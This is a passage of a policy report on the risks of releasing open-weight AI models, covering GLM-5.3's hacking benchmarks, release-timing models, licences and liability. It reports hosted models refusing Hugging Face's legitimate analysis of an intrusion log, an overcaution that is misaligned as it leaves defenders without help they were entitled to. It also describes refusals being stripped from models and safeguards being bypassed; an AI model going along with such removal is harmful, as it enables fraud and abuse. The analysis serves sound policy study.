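4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could improve the defences in response.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

If the same facts are on Wikipedia, a model that accurately describes a dangerous pathogen adds little at the fourth step, even though it may look alarming at the first. Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from voice-cloning scams to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies did not show on their own that open-weight models had made society less safe, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

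Whom withholding or staging a release delays depends on what the assessor compares the release with. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities, while Kimi K3, which people could already download, scored 80.0. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn vulnerabilities into working attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 105 of 869 tasks within two hours and Kimi K3 completed 36. GLM-5.3 was therefore slightly better than other open weights at finding vulnerabilities, but much better at turning them into attacks.

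The closed model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 216 of the same tasks. Someone who could already get past its safeguards gained no new ability from GLM-5.3, but no longer had to hide from a host. Kapoor and colleagues warn that a comparison with hosted access should credit the host's safeguards only with what they achieve in practice.

### The verdicts of 2024

The baseline depends on the date, so the same weights can add a lot of risk one year and very little the next. In early 2024, GLM-5.3 would have been far ahead of anything the public could use. By late 2027 it may be one of many downloadable models with similar skills, and an assessor could then reasonably call its marginal risk low without finding any mistake in an earlier assessment that rated the risk higher.

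In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that the marginal risk of open-weight models was low for automated vulnerability detection. Attackers already had other tools for finding flaws, defenders could use the same models, and the team knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded with open-weight models. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved.

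Both assumptions look much weaker after GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) also reports that researchers at Dream found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. This is weaker evidence, because open-source agent software can run on a closed model. The 2024 verdict was also narrow, because Kapoor and colleagues said malware needed a separate analysis. GLM-5.3's largest gains are in writing attacks, not in finding flaws.

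Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images made without the subject's consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but fine-tuned open models, many of which run on a phone or laptop, had made it much easier for people without special skill. They thought it was too late to stop general-purpose models from spreading, but feasible to act against models of specific people and against the images themselves. Civitai has since banned models of specific people, and the Take It Down Act has targeted the images, with partial success.

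The older image models are still in circulation, so releasing one more of similar quality probably adds little harm now, even though open image models as a group may be doing great harm. An assessor needs to specify whether they are assessing a single release or all of them.

Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework is not a complete guide to release decisions, because it doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover unforeseen dangers. It also gives no method for estimating how soon others will catch up, which a developer needs to know before deciding to wait.

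### A model of who gets delayed

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares how long sophisticated attackers and defenders wait for a substitute when a developer withholds a model. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, may still steal the weights, train an imitation, buy access through a middleman or download a rival's model. Defenders, the many organisations and volunteers who protect software, may find a substitute too, but perhaps more slowly. Commey assumes that each group gets its substitute at a random time T and at a constant rate λ per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years. The rate is λS for sophisticated attackers and λD for defenders.

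The chance that a group has a substitute by time t is

Pr(T ≤ t) = 1 − exp(−λt)

Immediate release raises that chance to 1. If the model is worth q units of capability to the group, release adds

q × [1 − (1 − exp(−λt))] = q·exp(−λt)

Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are about 12½ and 17 months. Opportunists, who would misuse a model only if it were easy to get, are assumed here to have no substitute, so their rate is zero.

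| Time after the decision | Added for sophisticated attackers | Added for defenders | Added for opportunists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.79q | 0.84q | q |
| 1 year | 0.39q | 0.50q | q |
| 2 years | 0.15q | 0.25q | q |

Without the release, sophisticated attackers would have a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year, and defenders would have a 50% chance. Release therefore raises the chance of having access at one year by 39 percentage points for attackers and 50 for defenders. If the model is equally useful to both groups, release adds more for defenders at every date, because they would have waited longer without it.

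Commey's baseline assumes the model is slightly more useful to attackers (q = 1.10) than to defenders (q = 0.95). With those values, release adds more for attackers during roughly the first seven months and more for defenders after that. If attackers' rate were 0.2 and defenders' 1.5, release would instead add 3.7 times as much for attackers as for defenders after a year.

These rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber skills by four to seven months, but that figure measures the time between two releases, not how long a particular group takes to get and use a substitute.

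Defenders can be delayed even when models are available to them. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models in July 2026, its team wanted AI help with a record of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. The team first tried hosted models, which refused because the record contained real attack commands. It finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Commey cites the incident as evidence that defenders can have access to a hosted model and still be unable to use it when they need it, but adds that one case cannot show how often this happens.

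However, attackers and defenders often get their substitute from the same open release by another developer, which reaches both on the same day. Commey assumes that the two groups' waiting times are independent, which rules out shared events like this. Where such releases are the main source of substitutes, the two rates should be close together, and much of the difference between 0.39 and 0.50 would disappear.

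### Defensive value, opportunists and irreversible loss

Even if defenders gain more capability than sophisticated attackers, release may do more harm than good. Commey multiplies each group's added capability, ΔC, by φ, the amount of protection or harm that the group produces with one unit of it. On security grounds alone, release comes out ahead at a given date if

φD·ΔCD > φS·ΔCS + φO·ΔCO + I

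Here O stands for opportunists, and I is the expected loss from being unable to recall the weights.

Using the one-year figures with q equal to 1, assume that a unit of capability prevents as much harm in defenders' hands as it causes in sophisticated attackers' hands. Defenders' gain of 0.50 then exceeds sophisticated attackers' gain of 0.39 by 0.11. But opportunists gain a full unit, so if they did even an eighth as much harm per unit as sophisticated attackers, release would make security worse, even before counting any irreversible loss.

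The calculation is sensitive to the assumption that opportunists have no substitute. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes hackers who buy purpose-built malicious models, jailbreak prompts and stolen API keys from other criminals, so some of them had alternatives before they could download GLM-5.2. Opportunists can also wait for another developer to release a comparable open-weight model. If that would take four months on average, their rate would be 3 a year, and release would add only about 0.05q after one year. Assuming a rate of zero is reasonable for a model well ahead of everything people can download, but not for one that only matches its open-weight rivals.

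The case for release is also stronger when a hostile state already has an equivalent model, because withholding then takes nothing away from that state and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Withholding could still be right, but it would have to be justified by the threat from opportunists and the risk of irreversible losses.

### What the parameter scans found

Commey also built a fuller version of the model, which includes benefits such as privacy, competition and local control, and used it to compare four policies:

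- controlled access, in which the developer keeps the weights and decides who may use the model;
- early access for selected defenders, followed by publication;
- immediate publication with ordinary safeguards;
- immediate publication with minimal restrictions.

With the baseline values, early access for 1.72 years scored best, narrowly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, because it is close to the calculation's two-year maximum.

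Commey then varied 13 inputs together over 2,048 combinations. Publication with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and publication with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access came out best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones.

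The table shows which inputs change the result. For each input, it gives the share of combinations in which controlled access was the best policy when that input was in the lowest quarter of its range and when it was in the highest.

| Input | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at which attackers find substitutes, relative to defenders | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Harm from opportunists | 2.5% | 38.2% |
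| Other benefits of openness | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| Possible loss from failures of the controlled system | 25.8% | 12.7% |

The argument that determined attackers will get the technology anyway has some merit here, but the harm from opportunists matters considerably more. Commey lists that harm among the unmeasured quantities.

How well publication with safeguards does depends on another uncertain figure. Commey assumes in the baseline that ordinary safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, even though sophisticated users can remove them, and reduce the model's value to defenders by 13%. But opportunists can often download a version with the safeguards already removed, so 62% may be too optimistic. The scans varied this figure between 30% and 85% in the main set of combinations.

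### When a head start protects anyone

Early access helps defenders only if they finish putting their protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Commey writes this condition as

TP < min(TS, τ)

where TP is the time at which the selected defenders have deployed their protection, TS is the time at which sophisticated attackers get a substitute, and τ is the length of the early-access period. If defenders deploy at a constant rate μ, the chance of meeting the condition is

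μ / (μ + λS) × [1 − exp(−(μ + λS)τ)]

The baseline value of μ is 2.5 a year, or just under five months on average. Together with the attackers' rate of 0.95, it gives these chances:

| Length of early access | Chance that protection comes first |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9% |
| 4 months | 50% |
| 1 year | 70% |
| No limit | 72% |

A developer can lengthen the early-access period but can't stop other routes to a substitute, so even unlimited early access fails more than a quarter of the time. Extending early access beyond the first year adds almost no benefit.

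Real defenders seem to be slower than the baseline assumes. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the vulnerabilities that its Claude models have found in open-source software. By May 22, 2026, the company had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had fixed 97, according to figures quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 and maintainers had fixed 629.

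Even if all 629 of those fixes were for flaws reported by May 22, 61% of the flaws reported by then were still open more than five months later. At Commey's baseline rate, no more than a third would still have been open. The highest fix rate that fits Anthropic's figures is about 1.1 a year, which would reduce the chance that a flaw is fixed in a two-week period from 9% to about 4%.

This estimate is rough. Some reports are false alarms or describe bugs that maintainers see no need to fix, and maintainers may deal with the most dangerous bugs first. But it leaves out the time users take to install each fix.

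Human review slows this work more than lack of access to a capable model does. Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November, but outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them, and Anthropic says that review sets the pace. A longer head start would therefore achieve more if somebody also paid for reviewers and maintainers.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights until August 28 while selected security partners tested the model. The company said the model's hacking skills had developed faster than expected. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying an open release.

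Developers have delayed releasing weights for widely varying lengths of time. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it in 2019. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after opening hosted access. Meta released Llama 3.1 on the day it announced the model, as did DeepSeek with DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI with gpt-oss.

Two weeks was a very short head start for defenders. Ten days before the weights came out, noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) looked at Z.AI's public list of the flaws its models had found. All but 53 of the 2,436 flaws were still under embargo, meaning Z.AI was withholding the details, usually to give maintainers time to prepare a fix. Some may already have had fixes, but a maintainer who learned of a serious flaw in mid-August had little time to repair it, and users had less time to install the repair.

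Z.AI added the two weeks for a comprehensive safety evaluation, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), so it would be unfair to judge the delay only as a patching period. An evaluation can be worth waiting for if a bad result would stop the release, but Z.AI doesn't seem to have said what result would have stopped this one. The published model's safeguards were still easy to bypass in outside tests.

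The delay probably made little difference to sophisticated attackers, some of whom could already misuse closed models that were better at hacking. It held opportunists back for two weeks, and hardware still holds some of them back. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the minimum memory at 217 gigabytes, which would take three H100 processors, though opportunists can rent those.

Z.AI kept one condition for after publication, a licence term requiring any company with annual revenue above $10 billion to pass a security review before offering GLM-5.3 to others as a hosted service. The condition applies to a few very large hosts, not to people who run the model themselves. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws.

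### Stages that depend on evidence

Thinking Machines proposes to widen access based on evidence rather than a set date. Defenders would first use the model through an API to find and repair weaknesses. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune it on the company's computers, for example to build tools that detect attacks. Vetted safety researchers could examine its internal workings, and the public would get monitored access, so the company could see how people try to misuse the model while it can still respond. The company might then publish the weights, but it says the sequence need not end in publication.

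Hosted fine-tuning gives users much of the freedom that makes open weights attractive. It is riskier than ordinary API access but less risky than publishing the weights.

This plan fits the defender-first condition better than a fixed two-week delay does. Commey similarly recommends tying publication to milestones, such as testing patches and protecting a certain share of important open-source projects. Without such milestones, outsiders can't tell whether privileged access gave defenders a real head start or protected nobody. Thinking Machines has not yet said what evidence would justify each step, or what would make it stop.

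Even with clear milestones, every wider stage would admit more people who might misuse the model, but the company accepts that defenders cannot learn to cope with capable models without access to them. Attackers may also find a substitute while the developer waits for evidence. If a rival publishes an equivalent model halfway through, the remaining stages delay only the people who would have used this one, and the developer may as well reconsider the whole plan. Commey suggests reopening a release decision whenever new foreign weights appear or the cost of running models falls sharply.

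### Small increments across many releases

A developer can apply a marginal test honestly and still contribute to a large increase in risk. The small increases that Tse and colleagues warn about, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, can add up quickly. Suppose developers compare each new model with the most dangerous one already available, and publish it if the risk is no more than 5% higher. If each release adds the full 5% and becomes the baseline for the next, the risk doubles after 15 releases (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08), even though every model passed the test.

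A large jump in open-weight capability makes later releases look smaller. Before GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that completed 110 ExploitGym tasks in two hours would have tripled Kimi K3's result. Now the same model would look like a minor addition to the available open-weight models. Assessors should therefore be strictest with the release that raises the baseline, because it makes the next developer's release easier to justify.

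The problem can arise even when releases don't come one after another. If two developers plan to publish equally dangerous models in the same month, each can truthfully say that its own release adds almost no risk because the other is coming anyway, though together they add the whole risk. In Commey's terms, each developer's plan raises the rate at which people would find a substitute for the other's model, which lowers the risk that the other's release appears to add.

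Thinking Machines relied mainly on a comparison with existing open-weight models when it released Inkling. But it called a finding that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient", and it also considered whether Inkling would make existing capabilities easier to use.

One remedy is to compare every release with what was available on a fixed date, as well as with the current baseline. An assessor who used February 2024 as the reference point would see the total increase in downloadable hacking ability since then, however many steps it took. Tse and colleagues recommend a less definite remedy, which is to review periodically whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold for release.

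A fixed baseline is awkward for a developer acting alone, because if its rivals have already published equivalent models, withholding its own would deprive some users of a better or cheaper tool and barely reduce the total risk. A limit agreed by several developers, or imposed by a government before any of them published, would reduce that risk much more. The limit would also have to change as society's defences improve.

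## Who should answer for harm after release

Suppose a fraudster uses a downloaded model to trick a small firm into sending away its savings. The developer had trained the model to refuse such work, a hobbyist removed the refusals, a registry listed the altered version, and a bank approved the payment. The fraudster caused the loss, though the others may have contributed. A phone call from the bank may have been the easiest way to prevent it, but whether the bank should pay also depends on who meant harm, who took an unreasonable risk, who profited and who can afford to compensate the firm.

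### From control to blame

The claim that only the model is left to control is about preventing harm. Even if no one but the developer could have prevented a harm, holding the developer accountable assumes that it could have done so without an unreasonable burden and that it had a duty to do so. People easily overlook these two assumptions.

A developer can also use the claim to avoid blame by saying, truthfully, that it had no control over the copy when somebody misused it. That is a weak excuse, because the developer chose to give up control. It would be fairer to judge the developer by what it knew, or should have found out, before it published the weights.

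Narayanan and Kapoor suggest in *AI safety is not a model property* that people still believe that safety is a model property because it would be convenient for everyone if it were true. A company could establish that its model was safe enough to release, and researchers could work on safety with their existing technical methods. Accountability would also be simple, since a company would be liable only if its model's safety guarantees failed.

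This explains why the belief might be popular, but it doesn't show whether the belief is true. The simple rule would also settle little for open weights. If the guarantee covered altered copies, the developer would be in breach as soon as somebody removed the model's refusals. Limiting it to the original would let the developer escape responsibility for most deliberate misuse.

### The cheapest preventer

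Narayanan and Kapoor point to the least cost avoider principle, which places a duty on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. If a precaution costs c and prevents a share r of an expected loss L, it is worth taking when

c < rL

The cheapest preventer is the party with the lowest cost per dollar of loss prevented, or c/(rL), where c is the party's cost, r is the fraction of the loss it prevents, and L is the loss if nobody acts. In an invented example, frauds committed with one model stripped of its safeguards would cost $10 million a year if nobody acted.

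| Party and precaution | Cost | Loss prevented if it acts alone | Cost per dollar prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer makes refusals harder to remove | $2 million | $1 million | $2.00 |
| Registry delists stripped versions | $50,000 | $2 million | $0.025 |
| Banks check unusual payments | $3 million | $6 million | $0.50 |

The registry is the cheapest preventer, but its precaution leaves $8 million of losses. If the banks' checks would also stop 60% of those remaining losses, they would save another $4.8 million, still more than they cost. The developer's precaution costs more than it saves, so the principle would not require it here.

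The answer could be very different for a model that helps people make a dangerous virus. Leaving the relevant documents out of the training data can be cheap, whereas developing a vaccine takes years. The developer, perhaps along with the companies that sell synthetic DNA, might then be able to prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

Under this principle, the party that should do the work need not be the one that should pay for it. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have a moral duty to cover part of the cost of harmful uses to society, because developers profit from the beneficial uses. They add that the law has no tool to enforce this. A legislature could require banks to check payments and make developers contribute to the cost. The argument from profit applies more strongly to a company that sells hosted access to its open model than to a university that gives one away.

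### Why the developer might owe the most

Every later use of the weights depends on the developer's decision to publish them, which nobody can reverse. The developer is also the only party that can assess the whole risk before release. It can test the model with the refusals removed, and it knows what it left out of the training data. Someone who later compresses the model for home computers may know none of this, and a company hosting the model sees only its own customers.

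Victims may also find it hard to get compensation from anyone else. Many of those who strip refusals from models are individuals who have published only one modified model, and they may be anonymous or have little money. A court can deal with one company much more easily than with a thousand hobbyists, unless the company is in a country whose courts won't cooperate.

Liability would also change incentives, because a developer that never pays for harm has little financial reason to delay a risky release. But most of the benefits of open weights also go to others, including hospitals and researchers who pay the developer nothing. A developer that had to pay for all the harm but could charge for almost none of the benefit would probably release too little.

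Causation would be difficult to prove, because the developer could argue that the fraudster would have used another free model instead. That comparison is useful when deciding whether to release a model, but it is a poor rule for compensation, because the developers of two equivalent models could each escape liability by pointing to the other.

### Modifiers, hosts and distributors

The case for spreading responsibility is that other people make harmful choices after the release. Someone who strips a model's refusals and publishes the result deliberately removes a protection, and a host that ignores obvious abuse is also making a choice.

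Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a workshop with GitHub in April 2024, divides the work of reducing risk among model providers, adapters, hosting services and application developers. To prevent sexual images made without consent, for example, providers can screen their training data, and providers and adapters can add content filters. Hosting services can act against models designed to make such images, and application developers can detect the images and let users report them. Social media platforms can limit how far the images spread.

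Partnership on AI warns that when so many parties are involved, no one may end up responsible for harm. A company that trains, hosts and sells a closed model itself has fewer others to blame. Partnership on AI also distinguishes malicious use from reckless use. A rule aimed only at malicious users would miss those who modify a model recklessly, such as the well-meaning biology start-up in METR's example.

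*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that commercial distributors of open-weight models bear proportionate legal responsibility for foreseeable harms. It draws on the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software. Limiting responsibility to commercial distributors would probably exempt a hobbyist who uploads files for free, but not a business that charges for access to a model stripped of its refusals. The harm must also be foreseeable, and since people have published thousands of stripped models, a developer can hardly say that it did not expect anyone to remove its refusals.

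Narayanan and Kapoor would start by requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. This seems reasonable, because the duty would fall on companies that can observe the use. It would not cover a model running on somebody's laptop, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it would not be enough.

### The European Union's rules

According to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the EU's AI Act exempts providers of general-purpose models from some transparency duties if they use a qualifying free and open-source licence, but the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The copyright rules apply whether or not a provider is exempt. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that the Act's duty to disclose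 safety risks mainly concerns models trained with more than 10^25 calculations.

According to Tse and colleagues, the developer of an open model with systemic risk must evaluate it, run adversarial tests, track and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. The cybersecurity duty makes most sense before release, because afterward anyone can download the weights for free.

The code of practice that accompanies the Act is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes duties to manage safety risks throughout a model's life. Özcan and colleagues report that, because this is hard to do for copies the developer cannot see, the code instead encourages developers of open weights to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

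Tse and colleagues say that someone who modifies a model also becomes its provider once the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A company that greatly improves a model's knowledge of virology would probably qualify.

The case is less clear when somebody only removes the model's refusals. That barely changes what the model knows, but it makes the knowledge much easier to misuse, so a regulator might decide that the systemic risk has changed. A hobbyist who ran a free tool for an afternoon could then owe evaluations and incident reports they have no means to produce. If the regulator decided that the risk had not changed, nobody would have a provider's duties for the modified version itself.

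### Guidance in China and disclosure in California

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a new version of its AI safety framework on September 14, 2026. It prepared the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) had already described growing Chinese concern about the abuse of open-source models.

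TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) calls for clear and separate safety responsibilities for model developers, service providers and users. It points out the familiar weaknesses of open models' safeguards, but also that the company behind a closed model designs the safeguards alone and that outsiders struggle to check them.

According to Tse and colleagues, the committee advises developers of open models and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and their own security responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses. The framework is non-binding guidance, but Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law told 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. Chinese developers may therefore take it more seriously than its legal status suggests.

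In the United States, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act also requires developers to disclose safety risks. Chae and colleagues put its threshold for training compute at 10^26 calculations, ten times the European figure. Disclosure can show what a developer knew, but it doesn't settle who should compensate a victim. The federal Take It Down Act places duties on people who publish intimate images and on the sites that host them, not on developers.

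### Licences and use policies

A developer can try to pass some responsibility to users through a licence, which lets them copy and change the model under certain conditions. Some licences include a use policy that prohibits uses such as making weapons or spying on people. Others, such as the MIT and Apache licences, allow almost any use.

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. They found a use policy for only 21.2% of them, while 61.4% had a permissive licence. *Economies of Open Intelligence* finds that licences with use policies have been taking a share of downloads from unrestricted ones, so use policies may be becoming more common.

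A use policy may also have little legal force. Chae and colleagues give several reasons:

- American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, without making sure that users notice them.
- A permissive licence grants broad rights that can override a separate policy. Alibaba's Qwen models mostly have such a licence, and their model cards do not mention the company's usage policy.
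- Open-source licences rely on copyright, and weights may not qualify for copyright because it requires a human author.
- The developer of an open-weight model usually can't see who breaks the rules.

A use policy can still influence a company whose lawyers read it. It could also count against the developer, because a detailed list of forbidden uses shows that the developer foresaw them.

### What model cards leave out

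Modifiers and hosts can take sensible precautions only if they know what they have downloaded. Developers usually describe a model in a model card, a document on its download page. Nearly all of the 500 models had one, but about a quarter lacked any section specifically on safety.

Chae and colleagues complain that many safety sections offer only general warnings, such as that a model may produce harmful content. These sections often leave out how the developer tested the model, what went wrong and when the safeguards fail. Many cards also don't say whether the developer trained the model on another model's output, so users can't tell where its refusal behavior came from.

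The researchers measured the model cards' coverage partly by searching for safety-related words, which is a weak measure of quality, but the cards for the most popular models contained no more of these words than the others. User demand evidently hasn't been enough to produce better documentation. This weakens the case for moving responsibility downstream, because it is unfair to blame someone who modifies a model for a danger that the developer knew about and left out of the card.

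### Whether restrictions survive in derivatives

When someone fine-tunes a model, the new weights keep many of the old capabilities, but the licence terms carry over only if that person restates them. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied how often people do this in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*. They collected records of 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and traced which ones derived from others. They followed 1,916 original models with ethical restrictions through 133,812 descendants.

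The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 generations. Xu and colleagues also found that 38% of models after one generation, and only 9% after seven, had public records complete enough to show whether restrictions applied. They call the depth at which the share falls below 20% the "governance horizon". The first-generation figure probably matters more in practice, because most derivatives are only a few steps from the original.

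Models made by merging others were somewhat more likely to end up with a permissive licence when their parents' terms conflicted (6.6%) than when all the parents had restrictions (4.5%), but missing records were a far bigger problem.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) also reports that licences tend to drift from restrictive to permissive as people modify models. The licence for Google's Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, but this keeps the terms attached only if people comply.

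In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced licence terms through 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application on GitHub. Licences written for machine learning, which often restrict how people may use a model, survived only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. Of 321 applications that used the code-writing model StarCoder and declared a licence, 314 had dropped StarCoder's terms.

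This does not prove that 314 developers broke the rules, because an application's licence may cover only its own code and the model's terms could still apply separately. But someone who reads only the application's label would not learn about the model's terms. Xu and colleagues stress that a legal duty remains even if the public record of it disappears.

Hugging Face could improve the licence record. Xu and colleagues simulated rules for models with no clear licence. Having these models inherit their parents' terms did not change the governance horizon when the site enforced the rule for fewer than half of them, partly because many had no ancestor with clear terms. Requiring a declaration for every model worked better. At 75% enforcement, the horizon rose from 7 generations to an average of 19.8, although the simulations varied widely. But when the original terms were unknown, the simulated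 rule labelled the model restrictive, which makes the record more complete but not necessarily more accurate.

Better records would help honest companies comply and help investigators trace a model's history, but they would not stop fraudsters, who have no reason to follow a licence.

### The July 2026 positions

The dispute over responsibility became more public in July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the model came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering restrictions on Chinese models.

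The industry's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), followed on July 24. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers cannot control weights after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They oppose banning open weights, arguing that they increase competition, give customers more control and help defenders. They also argue that closed models are not inherently safe, and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure. They want protections to address "real and demonstrated harms".

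That last standard suits fraud and fake nudes, where regulators can learn from early cases and change the rules, much better than it suits a pandemic, where the first demonstration could be the disaster itself. The letter also leaves open who should pay when harm occurs. More than 200 organisations eventually signed it, including Hugging Face, Ollama and Venice, which might all have new duties if governments extend responsibility to intermediaries.

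In a July 27 post on Anthropic's site, Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He agreed with the signatories about competition and customer control, but did not agree that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers.

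Amodei proposes mandatory pre-release tests of both open and closed models for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The tests would show whether open weights add to the risk and whether developers can reduce it. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate because it also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

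Critics suspect a commercial motive. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and others worry that closer scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release their own. The exemption for less capable models would reduce that danger, but a small company that built a very capable model would still have to pay for the tests or find someone else to.

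Amodei's proposal puts the main duty on the developer while it still has full control of the model. It does not cover who should compensate victims afterwards, but a court could use the test results to help decide. If they showed a serious danger and the developer published anyway, the developer would struggle to blame everything on the people who later misused the model. A developer that tested carefully and found little would have a much better defence, especially if somebody else had added the dangerous capability.
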